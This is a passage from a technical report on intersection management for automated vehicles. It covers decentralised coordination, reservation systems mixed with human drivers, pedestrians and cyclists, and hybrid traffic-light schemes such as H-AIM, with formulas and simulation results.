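Researchers have also designed systems in which the cars coordinate among themselves. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes one for quiet intersections, where a manager would cost too much. An approaching car first listens for other cars' announcements. Once it is within 75 metres, it announces when it will enter and leave, and repeats the announcement until it has crossed. If the announcements of two moving cars conflict, the one that will leave the intersection earlier has priority. A car that has already stopped at the intersection has priority over one that is still moving.

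In simulations of two single-lane roads, this system handled about 0.7 cars a second, twice as many as a four-way stop. In light traffic it caused almost no delay, compared with about 3 seconds at the stop signs and 18 at a traffic light. In heavier traffic, VanMiddlesworth and colleagues recommend a manager.

In the reservation system, a car stays out of the intersection if it hears nothing from the manager. Without a manager, cars enter unless they hear a conflicting announcement, so a lost message could hide a car that is about to cross. To reduce this risk, cars need a radio delay below 20 milliseconds and must announce themselves for at least 0.4 seconds before entering. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues expected that occasional lost messages wouldn't cause collisions, but they left tests of communication failures, and the inclusion of human drivers, to future work.

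Cars can cheat in this system too, for example by claiming to have stopped when they haven't in order to gain priority. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest spot checks and penalties, like those for human drivers today. They concede that nothing can stop a determined saboteur from flooding the channel, although signed messages would identify the car responsible.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Robust Control Strategy for Decentralized Signal-Free Intersection Management*, criticise central schemes for having no protection if the controller fails. In their design, each car works out its own speed, but a coordinator at the intersection still passes information between the cars. If the coordinator broke down, the cars would lose that link. The design also assumes that messages arrive without delay and that there are no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians.

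Gadginmath and Tallapragada (2020), in *Data-Driven Distributed Intersection Management for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, spread nearly all of the manager's work among the cars and add a useful safeguard. Until a car has a plan for crossing, its speed must satisfy

$$v \le \sqrt{2bx}$$

where *b* is its strongest braking and *x* its distance from the intersection. With braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car 50 metres away may do at most 17 metres per second. If no plan ever arrives, it can still stop in time. Cars also keep enough distance to stop behind the car in front if coordination breaks down. But once cars on crossing paths have started to follow their plans, each depends on the others to keep to theirs, and this design too assumes that every vehicle is a CAV.

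### Relying on outside help

Communication between vehicles is still far from ready for this. Boban and colleagues found only limited deployments of V2X in October 2026. Among the unsolved problems in intersection management, they list safety during communication failures and reliable agreement among cars without a central manager. They add that cars can't coordinate manoeuvres with road users who aren't connected. Sharing sensor data would at least alert other cars to these road users, but it also needs a working radio link. Existing methods can fill short gaps in the data but struggle with long ones.

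A backup can fail when many cars need it at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut put out traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark intersections and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that the outage caused a backlog of these requests. The taxis drive with their own sensors and don't use reservations, so the outage didn't test an intersection manager. But a manager that came back online after an outage would receive a similar surge of requests, because every waiting car would send one at the same time.

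Waymo's cars have also got stuck while the signals were working. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, including some with flat batteries that had to wait for a tow. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several caused traffic jams in November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Dresner and Stone's safety estimate leaves out such stops because it counts only the vehicle and road faults that already cause accidents with human drivers.

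## Why do a few human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians undo the gains?

A few people who send no messages can undo much of the gain because the manager has to keep every path they might take clear for as long as they might be on it. A CAV requests only one path at one time. At a small intersection, a single human driver can take up about 40 times as much space and time as a CAV.

### What the manager has to keep clear

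A human-driven car makes no request, so the manager needs cameras or detectors in the road to detect it. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) assumes that such sensors can detect approaching vehicles in each lane, and treats any vehicle without a reservation as human-driven. But the sensors can't detect where the driver wants to go. If a lane allows left turns, right turns and going straight, the manager has to keep all three paths free.

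The driver also needs a visible signal, and a traffic light can't address one driver at a time. Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018), in *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that everyone in the lane sees the same green, even if the manager meant it only for the first car. When the light changes, some of the others will be too close to stop. Apart from a small allowance for the size of the car, the distance a driver needs is

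$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v_{\max}T$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *b* its braking rate, *v*ₘₐₓ the speed limit and *T* the driver's reaction time. At 30 mph, with the braking rate and reaction time from the traffic-light example, that is 43 metres. The manager has to assume that any driver closer than that will enter.

In the example with four tiles, a CAV going straight needs two tiles for 0.6 seconds each, or 1.2 tile-seconds. If a human driver arrives in a lane that allows all three movements, the manager has to keep crossing traffic off all four tiles, because the driver might turn left and a left turn touches all of them. Parks-Young and Sharon give an example of a signal phase with at least 5 seconds of green, 4 of yellow and 3 of red. Four tiles for 12 seconds make 48 tile-seconds, which is 40 times what the CAV needs. If the CAV's reservation includes a quarter-second margin at each end,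 the ratio is still about 22.

Malcolm and Bogenberger describe cars and red lights in the same mathematical form, which gives a second comparison. A car that reaches a point on the street at time *t* blocks a strip as wide as itself during

$$\left[\,t - g,\ \ t + \frac{l}{v} + g\,\right]$$

where *l* is its length, *v* its speed and *g* the safety gap. A red light blocks the whole width of the street for as long as it is red. On a 6-metre street, with a gap of 1 second, a 4-metre car of average width travelling at 30 km/h blocks 1.87 metres for about 2.5 seconds. A 12-second red blocks 6 metres for 12 seconds, over 15 times as much.

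Both comparisons overstate the loss when several human drivers arrive together, because they can share a green light. CAVs can use the same green if their paths don't cross those of the human drivers. The loss is greatest when a lone human driver arrives and every other vehicle is automated.

### How often is everyone automated?

The earlier calculation for ten vehicles works for a group of any size. If CAVs make up a share *p* of the traffic and mix at random with the rest, *n* vehicles are all automated with probability *pⁿ*:

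| CAV share of traffic at the intersection | 5 vehicles | 10 vehicles | 20 vehicles | Average time between human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 40 seconds |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 200 seconds |

The last column is based on 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every 2 seconds. If every human driver triggered a separate 12-second phase, those phases would take up 60% of the time with 90% CAVs, 30% with 95% and 6% with 99%. This is consistent with Parks-Young and Sharon's report that the original reservation system did no better than traffic lights when more than 10% of vehicles had human drivers.

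Real traffic doesn't mix at random. A company may run its driverless taxis mainly in one district, and CAVs may travel in platoons. Suppose the CAV share is 80% half the time and 100% the other half. The average share is still 90%, but the average chance that a group of ten is fully automated rises from 35% to 55%. Clustering of this kind always raises that average chance because *pⁿ* curves upward, but it doesn't help the places or hours with more human drivers. With 80% CAVs, only 11% of groups of ten would be fully automated. Spacing human drivers evenly has the opposite effect. If exactly every tenth vehicle had a human driver, every run of ten would include one.

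The formula measures how often the manager can rely on reservations alone, not how long vehicles are delayed. For example, a human driver turning right from one road may not affect a CAV on the far side of the intersection.

### Can anyone prove that a mixed intersection is safe?

Two groups of researchers have, but each had to limit what human drivers may do.

Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles*, extended Colombo and Del Vecchio's supervisor, which overrides vehicles only when they would otherwise crash. All the vehicles in this version have human drivers, but the supervisor can override only some of them. It can measure the position and speed of the others. For each uncontrolled car *γ* it calculates the earliest time *R*ᵧ when the car could enter the intersection and the latest time *P*ᵧ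 when it could leave. A controlled car *j* that enters at time *T*ⱼ and takes *P*ⱼ seconds to cross must satisfy

$$(T_j,\ T_j + P_j) \cap (R_\gamma,\ P_\gamma) = \varnothing$$

So the supervisor keeps controlled cars out for the whole time that the uncontrolled car might be inside.

The length of that interval depends on the range of driver behaviour the supervisor is designed to allow for. In the simulations by Ahn and colleagues, uncontrolled drivers accelerated or braked at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared and never went slower than 1.39 metres per second. Position measurements could be wrong by up to 3 metres. If such a driver is 50 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, the car could enter the conflict area as early as 4.2 seconds later and leave it as late as 7.0 seconds later, ignoring drag and smaller errors. The supervisor would keep other cars out for those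 2.8 seconds, although the car needs only half a second to cross the 5-metre area.

Half a metre per second squared is very gentle braking. The controlled cars in the same simulations could brake and accelerate five times as hard. If the uncontrolled driver could too, the interval would run from 3.6 to 31 seconds. A driver who was free to stop would have no latest exit time.

The supervisor keeps updating the interval, which shrinks as the car approaches. When the car in the example is 10 metres away, the interval is down to 1.2 seconds. But by then, a controlled car on the other road may already have had to brake.

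The proof also assumes that the supervisor is given each car's path and that uncontrolled cars don't crash into each other. The proof treats the intersection as a single space for one car at a time, except that uncontrolled cars may share it. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this rule keeps apart even two right-turning cars that could never touch. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* divides the intersection into several conflict areas, but its model has no uncontrolled vehicles.

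Ahn and colleagues tested their supervisor on three model cars, one of them driven by a person. None of the 509 recorded trajectories led to a collision. In 15 of them, or about 3%, errors exceeded the assumed limits, so the supervisor couldn't find a safe action and the cars had to stop before the intersection. The researchers had left the largest measurement and control errors out of those limits so that the test would fit in the laboratory. The supervisor's task was also easier because it could assume that the human-driven car would travel at between 13 and 15 centimetres per second.

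Liu and colleagues give drivers more freedom to brake and accelerate, but require them to obey the rules. Human drivers follow an ordinary traffic light, while automated cars ask a manager for permission. The procedure is as follows:

1. Roadside sensors track the human-driven cars, and drivers show where they are going with their turn signals.
2. The manager considers the automated cars' requests in order of distance, nearest first.
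3. It grants a request only if the car's path crosses no path that it has already granted and no path of a human driver who might be unable to stop.
4. A light that has turned yellow stays yellow until every driver who can't stop has gone through.

Liu and colleagues prove that no cars collide under these rules if the area is empty at the start and every car arrives at a safe distance from the car ahead. The proof doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light, follows too closely or forgets to signal. Drivers often forget to signal, and Parks-Young and Sharon avoid this problem by letting them choose any legal path without announcing it.

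The design loses much of the efficiency of reservations because a car keeps its whole path from the moment the manager grants it until the car has left the intersection. Two cars on crossing paths can't have permission at the same time, even if they would arrive several seconds apart. The 1997 token system had the same weakness. Liu and colleagues concede that uncertainty about human drivers reduces throughput, but they don't measure by how much.

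Under their rules, one human driver can also slow down a whole line of automated cars. An automated car with a human driver behind it must not brake harder than that driver could, so it needs a longer gap to the car in front. The formula for this gap includes the human's reaction time. If the car in front is automated, it now has a car behind it that brakes like a human-driven one, so it needs a longer gap too, and so on forward along the line. At a speed limit of 30 mph and with a reaction time of 1 second, each gap grows by 13.4 metres. Ten automated cars with a human driver behind them would take at least 9 seconds longer to pass than ten on their own.

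### How do people drive around automated cars?

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses sensor data from automated cars to study real encounters at intersections where there were no traffic lights and no road had priority. Waymo's dataset covers about 570 hours of driving in six US cities, and Lyft's covers more than 1,000 hours in Palo Alto, California. Both datasets record positions ten times a second in 20-second clips.

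The automated cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers did, but their caution sometimes led to situations that human drivers didn't expect, which could be dangerous. For example, a driver who expects the other car to go first may be surprised when it waits. People drove more consistently when they met an automated car than when they met another human driver. But Waymo's and Lyft's cars behaved differently from each other, so an intersection manager couldn't rely on one model of how people react to automated cars.

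One of the study's measures is the hardest braking that the second car would need to avoid a collision while the first is still in the way:

$$\max \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where *v* is the second car's speed and *d* its distance from the point where the paths cross. This measure shows how alarming a planned close pass would be for a human driver. In the successful version of the four-tile example, car B is 3.5 metres from the crossing point, and travelling at 12.5 metres per second, when the back of car A clears it. To stop in that distance, B would have to brake at 22 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres allow. It reaches the crossing point 0.28 seconds after A has left. A person in B's place would almost certainly brake or swerve well before that, and the manager's timetable would no longer be accurate.

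Evidence from ordinary roads also casts doubt on the safe gaps in Liu and colleagues' proof. Rahmani and colleagues review several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than they followed other human drivers. They also describe a Dutch experiment in which Soni and others found that drivers could take advantage of automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them.

It is uncertain how widely these findings apply. Jiao and others argue that the recordings may be biased because the automated car collects them, and that differences between drivers could explain some of the results. Zhao and others found that only people who trusted the technology followed more closely. The automated cars in this research drove cautiously and did not use reservations, so the results don't show how people would respond to cars that pass within a metre of each other at full speed.

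### People on foot and on bicycles

Pedestrians and cyclists will still use intersections when every vehicle is automated. Malcolm and Bogenberger note that early research on signal-free intersections ignored them. Niels, Mitrovic and colleagues observe in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of a New Integrated Intersection Control Scheme* that pedestrians and cyclists usually had little part in the strategies published up to then.

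A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 17.5 seconds to cross a six-lane street 21 metres wide, and spends 2.9 seconds in each lane. Ideally, the manager would close and reopen the lanes one by one. But if walking speeds range from 0.8 to 1.6 metres per second, a pedestrian could reach the last lane after 11 seconds or leave it after 26. The manager would have to keep that lane clear for about 15 seconds instead of 2.9, and longer if people might stop or turn back.

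Cyclists cause a similar problem because their speeds vary so much. A cyclist 50 metres from a 7-metre intersection, riding at 3 to 7 metres per second, could enter after as little as 7 seconds or leave after as long as 19. Crossing at a steady 5 metres per second takes less than 2 seconds. A phone or transmitter on the bicycle could alert the manager to the cyclist's approach, but the cyclist might still not arrive on time.

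Pedestrians can't just wait for a gap in the traffic either. If cars arrive at random at a rate *q* and a pedestrian needs a gap of *τ* seconds, the average wait is

$$w = \frac{e^{q\tau} - q\tau - 1}{q}$$

With 1,800 cars an hour arriving at random, a pedestrian waits an average of 29 seconds for a gap long enough to cross a two-lane street 7 metres wide. On the 21-metre street, the average wait is three and a half hours, assuming that the pedestrian needs all six lanes clear at once. Traffic lights create gaps that random traffic doesn't have, so a street without them needs some other way to stop the cars.

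### Scheduling a crossing

The most direct solution is to keep signals for people and remove them only for cars. Niels and colleagues first added demand-responsive pedestrian signals to an otherwise signal-free intersection. Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues (2024) then planned the pedestrian signals together with the cars' movements in *Optimization-Based Intersection Control for Connected Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*. Niels's doctoral thesis, *Integrated Intersection Control for Connected Automated Vehicles, Pedestrians, and Bicyclists* (2022), also includes cyclists, as does *Optimization-Based Autonomous Intersection Management* (Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study of a real site. This work assumes that every vehicle is connected and automated.

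A scheduled crossing makes either cars or pedestrians wait. Suppose a crossing opens every *C* seconds. People can step off the kerb for the first 5 seconds, and cars have to wait until the last of them is across. If that blocks cars for *c* seconds, the average delay is *c*²/2*C* for a car and (*C* − 5)²/2*C* for a pedestrian, as long as no queues form:

| Crossing opens every | Pedestrian's average wait | Car's average delay, 7-metre street | Car's average delay, 21-metre street |
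|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 25 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 40 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

All of these car delays are longer than those in Dresner and Stone's test without pedestrians, where delays under FCFS never exceeded 0.35 seconds. But they are well below the 12.6 seconds at the fixed-time traffic light in the first example, so in light traffic pedestrians take away only part of the gain. They matter more in heavy traffic, because a crossing that opens once a minute closes the 21-metre street to cars 38% of the time. Opening the crossing only when someone is waiting would help on quiet streets but not outside a busy railway station.

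Chen, Hu and Levin (2020), in *Stability-based analysis of autonomous intersection management with pedestrians*, propose an algorithm called AIM-ped for cars and pedestrians together. It draws on max-pressure control, which is closely related to the backpressure rule that Levin tested in Austin. Stability here means that queues don't keep growing, which is useful at a busy intersection, but a stable queue can still involve a long wait.

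*Autonomous intersection management with pedestrians crossing*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, removes the uncertainty by requiring pedestrians to cross in fully enclosed automated shuttles. The intersection manager can then plan a shuttle's route much as it would a car's. This solves the control problem, but people have to wait for a shuttle, get in and get out again, even when walking across the street might take only six seconds.

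Unless a site can keep all pedestrians out, the manager also needs a plan for someone who steps into the road unexpectedly. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) proposes that a CAV whose sensors detect a pedestrian should switch to an emergency mode and keep out of an area around that person, while all the other CAVs get new plans that allow for its change of course. This is much safer than Dresner and Stone's rule that cars ignore what they sense inside the intersection, but one pedestrian can now disrupt every car nearby. The framework is theoretical, and it too assumes that all vehicles are CAVs. *MPC-Based Method for Intersection Control in Mixed Traffic Environments* (Cao, Zhao and Bai, 2025) is unusual in covering automated vehicles, human drivers and pedestrians in one method.

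### Do signal-free streets favour cars?

The designs described in earlier sections minimise the delay or energy use of vehicles, or the time needed to serve them. None of their formulas includes a pedestrian's wait. A manager that optimised only for vehicles would choose the bottom row of the table above, or never open the crossing at all. A red light gives people on foot a regular chance to cross without asking for it or carrying a device.

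The formulas could include pedestrians, for example by adding their waiting time to the total that the manager minimises or by setting a maximum wait. Narrower streets would also help. The 6-metre lane-free street in Malcolm and Bogenberger's simulations takes 5 seconds to walk across, while the 9.6-metre street it could replace takes 8. The space saved could become pavement or a bicycle lane. But a city could also use the extra capacity to let in more cars, which would leave pedestrians with the same wide street and more traffic to cross.

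## Can reservations be combined with traffic lights for human drivers?

Reservations and traffic lights can work at the same intersection. Human drivers obey the light, and a CAV may cross on red if it has a reservation for space that no human driver could be using. In simulation, this reduces delay, but much of the reduction comes only when few human drivers are left.

### Crossing on red

Dresner and Stone call their version FCFS-Light. The manager controls real traffic lights and knows their timing in advance. It has no sensors for human-driven cars, so it assumes that there is one everywhere a human driver could legally be. When a CAV requests a reservation, the answer depends on the colour of its light at the time it would arrive:

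- If the light will be green, the manager grants the reservation.
- If it will be yellow, the manager refuses.
- If it will be red, the manager checks the tiles as in plain FCFS. It also refuses if a car from a lane with a green or yellow light could drive over any of them.

The space left for CAVs depends on which lanes have a green light at the same time. Dresner and Stone tested two patterns of green lights, which they call light models, at an intersection with three lanes in each direction.

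All-Lanes gives green to all three lanes from one direction, then to those from the next. The paths from those three lanes cover so much of the intersection that a CAV facing a red light can only turn right. Single-Lane gives green to one lane at a time, for example the northbound left-turn lane and then the northbound lane going straight, until all 12 lanes have had a green light. Most of the intersection stays free for CAVs, but each human driver has to wait for 11 other lanes.

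In *Sharing the Road*, Dresner and Stone (2007) also developed a way to switch between such configurations while the system is running. If the lights are always red, FCFS-Light becomes plain FCFS, and human drivers would never get across.

### Fewer human drivers, longer waits

Dresner and Stone simulated an hour of traffic for each combination of traffic level and human share. They published the delays as curves without exact values, but the order is clear:

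| Human drivers | Light model | Average delay of all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All-Lanes | The same as at an ordinary fixed-time light |
| 50% | All-Lanes | Slightly lower |
| 10% | All-Lanes | A little lower again |
| 5% | Single-Lane | Much lower |
| 1% | Single-Lane | Lower still, but above plain FCFS with no human drivers |

With half the cars automated, human drivers waited slightly longer than CAVs but no longer than at an ordinary light. They benefited a little because CAVs that left on red shortened the queue. The sharp drop between 10% and 5% human drivers coincides with the change of light model, so the smaller number of human drivers explains only part of it.

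The average also obscures how long the remaining human drivers waited. At 5%, they waited much longer than the CAVs. In lighter traffic, they also waited longer than they would have at an ordinary light. They were better off only in heavy traffic that exceeded the ordinary light's capacity.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each phase lasts 12 seconds, including 5 seconds of green, as in the earlier example. A full cycle then takes 48 seconds under All-Lanes and 144 under Single-Lane. A driver who meets no other traffic waits an average of 19 seconds under All-Lanes and 67 under Single-Lane. If human drivers make up 5% of traffic, their extra 48 seconds add only 2.4 seconds to the average for all vehicles, which the CAVs' savings can easily outweigh. Dresner and Stone accept the longer waits for human drivers because Single-Lane helps the other 95% or 99% of vehicles, but they suggest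 that a light that detects human drivers might spare them those waits.

### What can a car with cruise control promise?

CAVs under FCFS-Light also lose time because they get stuck behind human drivers waiting at a red light. In *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Au, Zhang and Stone (2015) tried to reduce the number of cars that have to wait by letting cars with a radio and some driver assistance make reservations too. A person still steers these cars, so they are not CAVs, but they do send messages, unlike the other human-driven vehicles in this report.

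The driver presses a button to request a reservation. If the manager grants it, an indicator lights up, and the driver presses a button again to hand over the controls that the car can operate itself. What the car can promise depends on its equipment:

- A car with only a radio can't promise an exact speed. It reserves the whole row of tiles along its lane for long enough to cover a range of speeds and arrival times.
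- A car with ordinary cruise control can promise to cross at a constant speed.
- A car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, can promise to follow a particular car that is going the same way.

For ordinary cruise control, the promise has the form

$$|v - v_0| < \varepsilon, \qquad |\theta| < \theta_{\max}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the promised speed, *ε* the largest error in speed, *θ* the steering angle and *θ*ₘₐₓ the largest angle at which the driver can steer reliably with cruise control on. The limit on steering rules out sharp turns. The manager then reserves every tile the car might cover within these limits.

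Even a loose commitment about when and how fast a car will cross greatly reduces the space that must be reserved for it. In the four-tile example, suppose a car with only a radio might cross at any speed from 8 to 12.5 metres per second and arrive at any moment within a one-second window. It would need its two tiles for about 2.4 seconds each, or 4.8 tile-seconds in total. That is four times what a CAV needs, but a tenth of the 48 tile-seconds needed for a lone human driver whose car sends nothing.

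Au and colleagues simulated an intersection with three lanes in each direction and 360 cars an hour in each lane. Cars that couldn't get a reservation obeyed a traffic light whose timing the researchers had optimised with commercial software. When all the cars were ordinary human-driven ones, the average delay was 39.9 seconds. When all of them had driver assistance and a radio, it was 22.4 seconds, which is 44% less. (The paper gives 46%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

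Up to a share of about 40%, these partly automated cars reduced delay almost as much as fully automated ones. Above that share, full automation had a growing advantage. Its benefit rose especially fast above 90%, and delay approached zero when every car was fully automated. In another test, Au and colleagues kept the share of ordinary human drivers at 10% and gradually replaced the partly automated cars with fully automated ones. Delay kept falling, but they concluded that in the end it depends on how many people insist on driving themselves.

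The kind of driver assistance in the cars made little difference. Au and colleagues attribute this to their simulated drivers, who controlled their cars very well. Real drivers might hold a speed or steering angle less reliably, and then the radio-only cars would need larger reservations.

*Efficient Intersection Control for Minimally Guided Vehicles* (Yang and Monterola, 2017) proposes a similar level of equipment without a central manager. A beacon at the intersection tracks the nearest cars and broadcasts their positions and speeds. A device in each car can then briefly brake or accelerate to keep the car clear of the others while the driver steers. The system could operate alongside traffic lights, but the driver can override the device at any time, so other cars can't fully rely on it.

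### Detecting an empty lane

FCFS-Light blocks the paths from a green lane even when the lane is empty. Sharon and Stone (2017) argue in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* that this is why it offers little benefit until 90% of vehicles are CAVs. Below that share, CAVs benefit mainly by turning right on red. Human drivers are allowed to do that too in most of the United States, so there may be no benefit there.

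Their solution, Hybrid Autonomous Intersection Management (H-AIM), adds sensors that count approaching vehicles in each lane. It distinguishes two kinds of path through the intersection:

- A green path is one that the traffic light currently allows.
- An active green path is a green path with a human-driven vehicle on it or in the lane leading to it.

Under H-AIM, the intersection manager refuses a reservation only if it conflicts with another reservation or with an active green path. Suppose the northbound lanes have a green light but are empty. FCFS-Light would refuse a reservation to an eastbound CAV going straight across them, whereas H-AIM would grant it because the empty lanes have no active green path.

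To find out whether a lane contains a human driver, the manager compares the number of vehicles that the sensors detect, *v*, with the number of different vehicles in that lane that have requested a reservation, *r*. If

$$v > r$$

it assumes that at least one has a human driver. A CAV whose radio fails therefore looks like a human-driven car, which costs time but is safe. Errors in the other direction would be dangerous. If a CAV sent a request from beyond the sensors' range while a human driver was within it, both counts would be one and the manager would miss the human driver. So the two counts must cover the same stretch of road, and the sensors must not miss any vehicles.

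Human drivers also mustn't change lanes within that stretch, because they could move into a lane the manager had treated as empty. Parks-Young and Sharon suggest a physical barrier to prevent this.

Sharon and Stone limited reservations to the next 3.5 seconds so that the sensors had time to detect approaching human drivers. At their speed limit of 25 metres per second, a car covers 87.5 metres in that time. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 104 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have to start slowing down before it could get a reservation.

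### Who gains from the first few automated cars?

H-AIM reduced delay for CAVs even when they made up only 1% of traffic, but the average delay across all vehicles may have barely changed. If each CAV saved 10 seconds and other vehicles saved nothing, the average saving would be 0.1 seconds per vehicle.

The effect on congestion was much smaller. In one test, 600 vehicles an hour arrived in each of the 12 lanes, which was more than the intersection could handle. The number that got through rose from 4,989 an hour with no CAVs to 5,013 at 1%, 5,065 at 10% and 5,367 at 50%. Sharon and Stone conclude that H-AIM doesn't reduce congestion until CAVs exceed 10%.

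In these runs, each lane allowed only one movement (left, straight or right). When Sharon and Stone allowed more than one movement in some lanes, 6,242 vehicles an hour got through with no CAVs. Allowing these extra movements therefore increased throughput more than automating half the cars did.

Their traffic light also had fixed timings. Parks-Young and Sharon tested H-AIM on models of three intersections in Utah, using traffic counts from a Friday in March 2019. Their benchmark was an actuated and adaptive light with no CAVs. An actuated light extends a green when more cars approach, and an adaptive one adjusts its settings to recent traffic. According to the delays listed in their *Technical Report* (2022), H-AIM with fixed timings needed a CAV share of roughly 50% to 70% before its delay was as low as the benchmark's. A city that replaced a modern light with the original H-AIM would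 therefore make traffic worse for much of the transition.

### Reservations at a light that changes its mind

Parks-Young and Sharon extended H-AIM to work with actuated and adaptive lights. The difficulty is that the manager no longer knows exactly when a light will change. For each phase, it therefore calculates the earliest end *e* and the latest end *l*:

$$e = s_e + g_{\min} + c, \qquad l = s_l + g_{\max} + c$$

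where *s*ₑ and *s*ₗ are the earliest and latest times the phase could start, *g*ₘᵢₙ and *g*ₘₐₓ the shortest and longest green, and *c* the yellow and red clearance time.

Suppose every phase has 5 to 12 seconds of green and 7 seconds of clearance. A phase that starts now ends in 12 to 19 seconds, and the next one ends in 24 to 38 seconds. The next phase could be running at any time between 12 and 38 seconds from now, so the manager has to treat that phase's paths as possibly green for at least those 26 seconds, although the phase itself can last at most 19.

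The uncertainty would grow with every further phase, but the manager doesn't plan that far ahead. If the sensors reach 250 metres and human drivers go no faster than 90 km/h, a driver who is still out of range could arrive in 10 seconds, so the manager refuses any reservation that would end 10 seconds or more from now. It also freezes the settings of an adaptive light while a reservation depends on them.

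The table shows the average delay in seconds for all vehicles with the extended version. "At least" marks values that underestimate the delay because some lanes were full and the simulator couldn't add more cars to them.

| CAV share of traffic | State Street | 900 East | 5600 West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | at least 32.5 | at least 33.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 27.2 | 28.1 |
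| 50% | 21.8 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Parks-Young and Sharon found statistically significant reductions in total delay when CAVs made up more than 15% of traffic, meaning that the reductions were too large to be a plausible result of chance in 20 simulations. With more simulations, they might have detected a smaller effect at a lower share, so the system doesn't suddenly start to work at 15%.

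Nor does it contradict the 1% reported in 2017, because the thresholds measure different things:

| CAV share | System | What improves | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | H-AIM | Delay of the CAVs | A fixed-time light |
| Above 10% | H-AIM | Queues and throughput | A fixed-time light |
| Above 15% | Extended H-AIM | Total delay of all vehicles | An actuated and adaptive light |
| Above 90% | FCFS-Light with Single-Lane | Average delay of all vehicles, by a large amount | A fixed-time light |

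The last few human drivers still slow traffic considerably under the extended version. At State Street, going from 90% to 100% CAVs saves 8.3 seconds, more than a quarter of the total reduction. At the other two intersections, it saves about 6 seconds.

The near-zero delays in the bottom row also depend on light traffic, where first come, first served works best. The three intersections averaged fewer than 180 vehicles an hour per lane, less than a quarter of what a lane could carry under the simple light in the first example.

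### Should automated cars have more freedom to turn?

The two H-AIM papers recommend conflicting turning rules. To encourage people to switch to CAVs while these are still rare, Sharon and Stone recommend letting CAVs turn from several lanes and limiting human drivers to one movement per lane, which leaves more space for reservations because human drivers have fewer possible paths. Parks-Young and Sharon recommend the same rules for everyone, because CAVs with more turning options than human drivers often blocked the road.

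For example, a CAV in the middle lane might need to turn left across a lane of human drivers who are going straight. It can't get a reservation while they keep coming, and everyone behind it has to wait despite the green light.

Two CAVs can also block each other if they are waiting to turn left from opposite directions, each with a human driver behind it. The manager has information that each lane contains a human driver, but not which vehicle that driver is in. It therefore keeps the path straight ahead from each lane free, and those paths cross the CAVs' turns. Neither CAV can move until the lights change, even though the human drivers are stuck behind them and can't use those paths.

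At 900 East, with fixed-time lights, the recorded average delay rose from 83 seconds with no CAVs to 109 at a 20% CAV share when CAVs had extra freedom, but fell to 56 when all vehicles followed the same rules. At 5600 West, extra freedom gave lower recorded delays up to a CAV share of 30% and higher ones from 40% to 70%. Many of these values are too low because lanes were full, so the exact differences are uncertain.

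The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Sharon and Stone meant their advice to give CAVs an advantage, and they too recommend the same flexible rules for everyone when the aim is to reduce congestion. Extra freedom can increase everyone's delay, so a city would need to test it at each intersection before allowing it.

### What do automated cars gain at an ordinary light?

Automated cars can reduce delay without an intersection manager if they follow each other more closely than human drivers do. *Evaluating the Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Signalized Intersections' Performance* (Makahleh, Noaman and Abdelfatah, 2025) reports 324 simulations of fully automated cars at ordinary traffic lights. When every car was automated, the average delay fell by up to 40% at an intersection with two lanes going straight and by up to 32% at one with three. About half of the maximum improvement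 was already reached when 20% of cars were automated. The gains were largest when the automated cars drove aggressively, few cars turned left and traffic was balanced between the approaches.

*MIXSim*, a traffic model by Muhammad Haris and Claudio Roncoli, shows how the effect depends on the gap between cars. The number of cars that can cross per second of green is

$$\mu = \frac{v}{v\bar{\tau} + L}$$

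where *v* is the speed, *τ̄* the average time gap between cars, weighted by the shares of CAVs and human drivers, and *L* the space that a stationary car takes up (5 metres). With gaps of 3 seconds for human drivers and 0.9 for CAVs, the total time that vehicles spent on the road or queuing to enter it fell as follows:

| CAV share of traffic | Single intersection | Grid of 16 intersections |
|---|---|---|
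| 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 64% | 48% |
| 75% | 84% | 70% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% |

These savings are probably far too high, because the model's human drivers leave unusually long gaps. At 30 km/h, a 3-second gap gives a headway of 3.6 seconds, almost twice the 1.9 seconds that Li and Prevedouros measured in Honolulu. With a headway of 1.5 seconds, the CAVs pass the light at 2.4 times the rate of the model's human drivers, but only about 1.3 times the rate of those in Honolulu.

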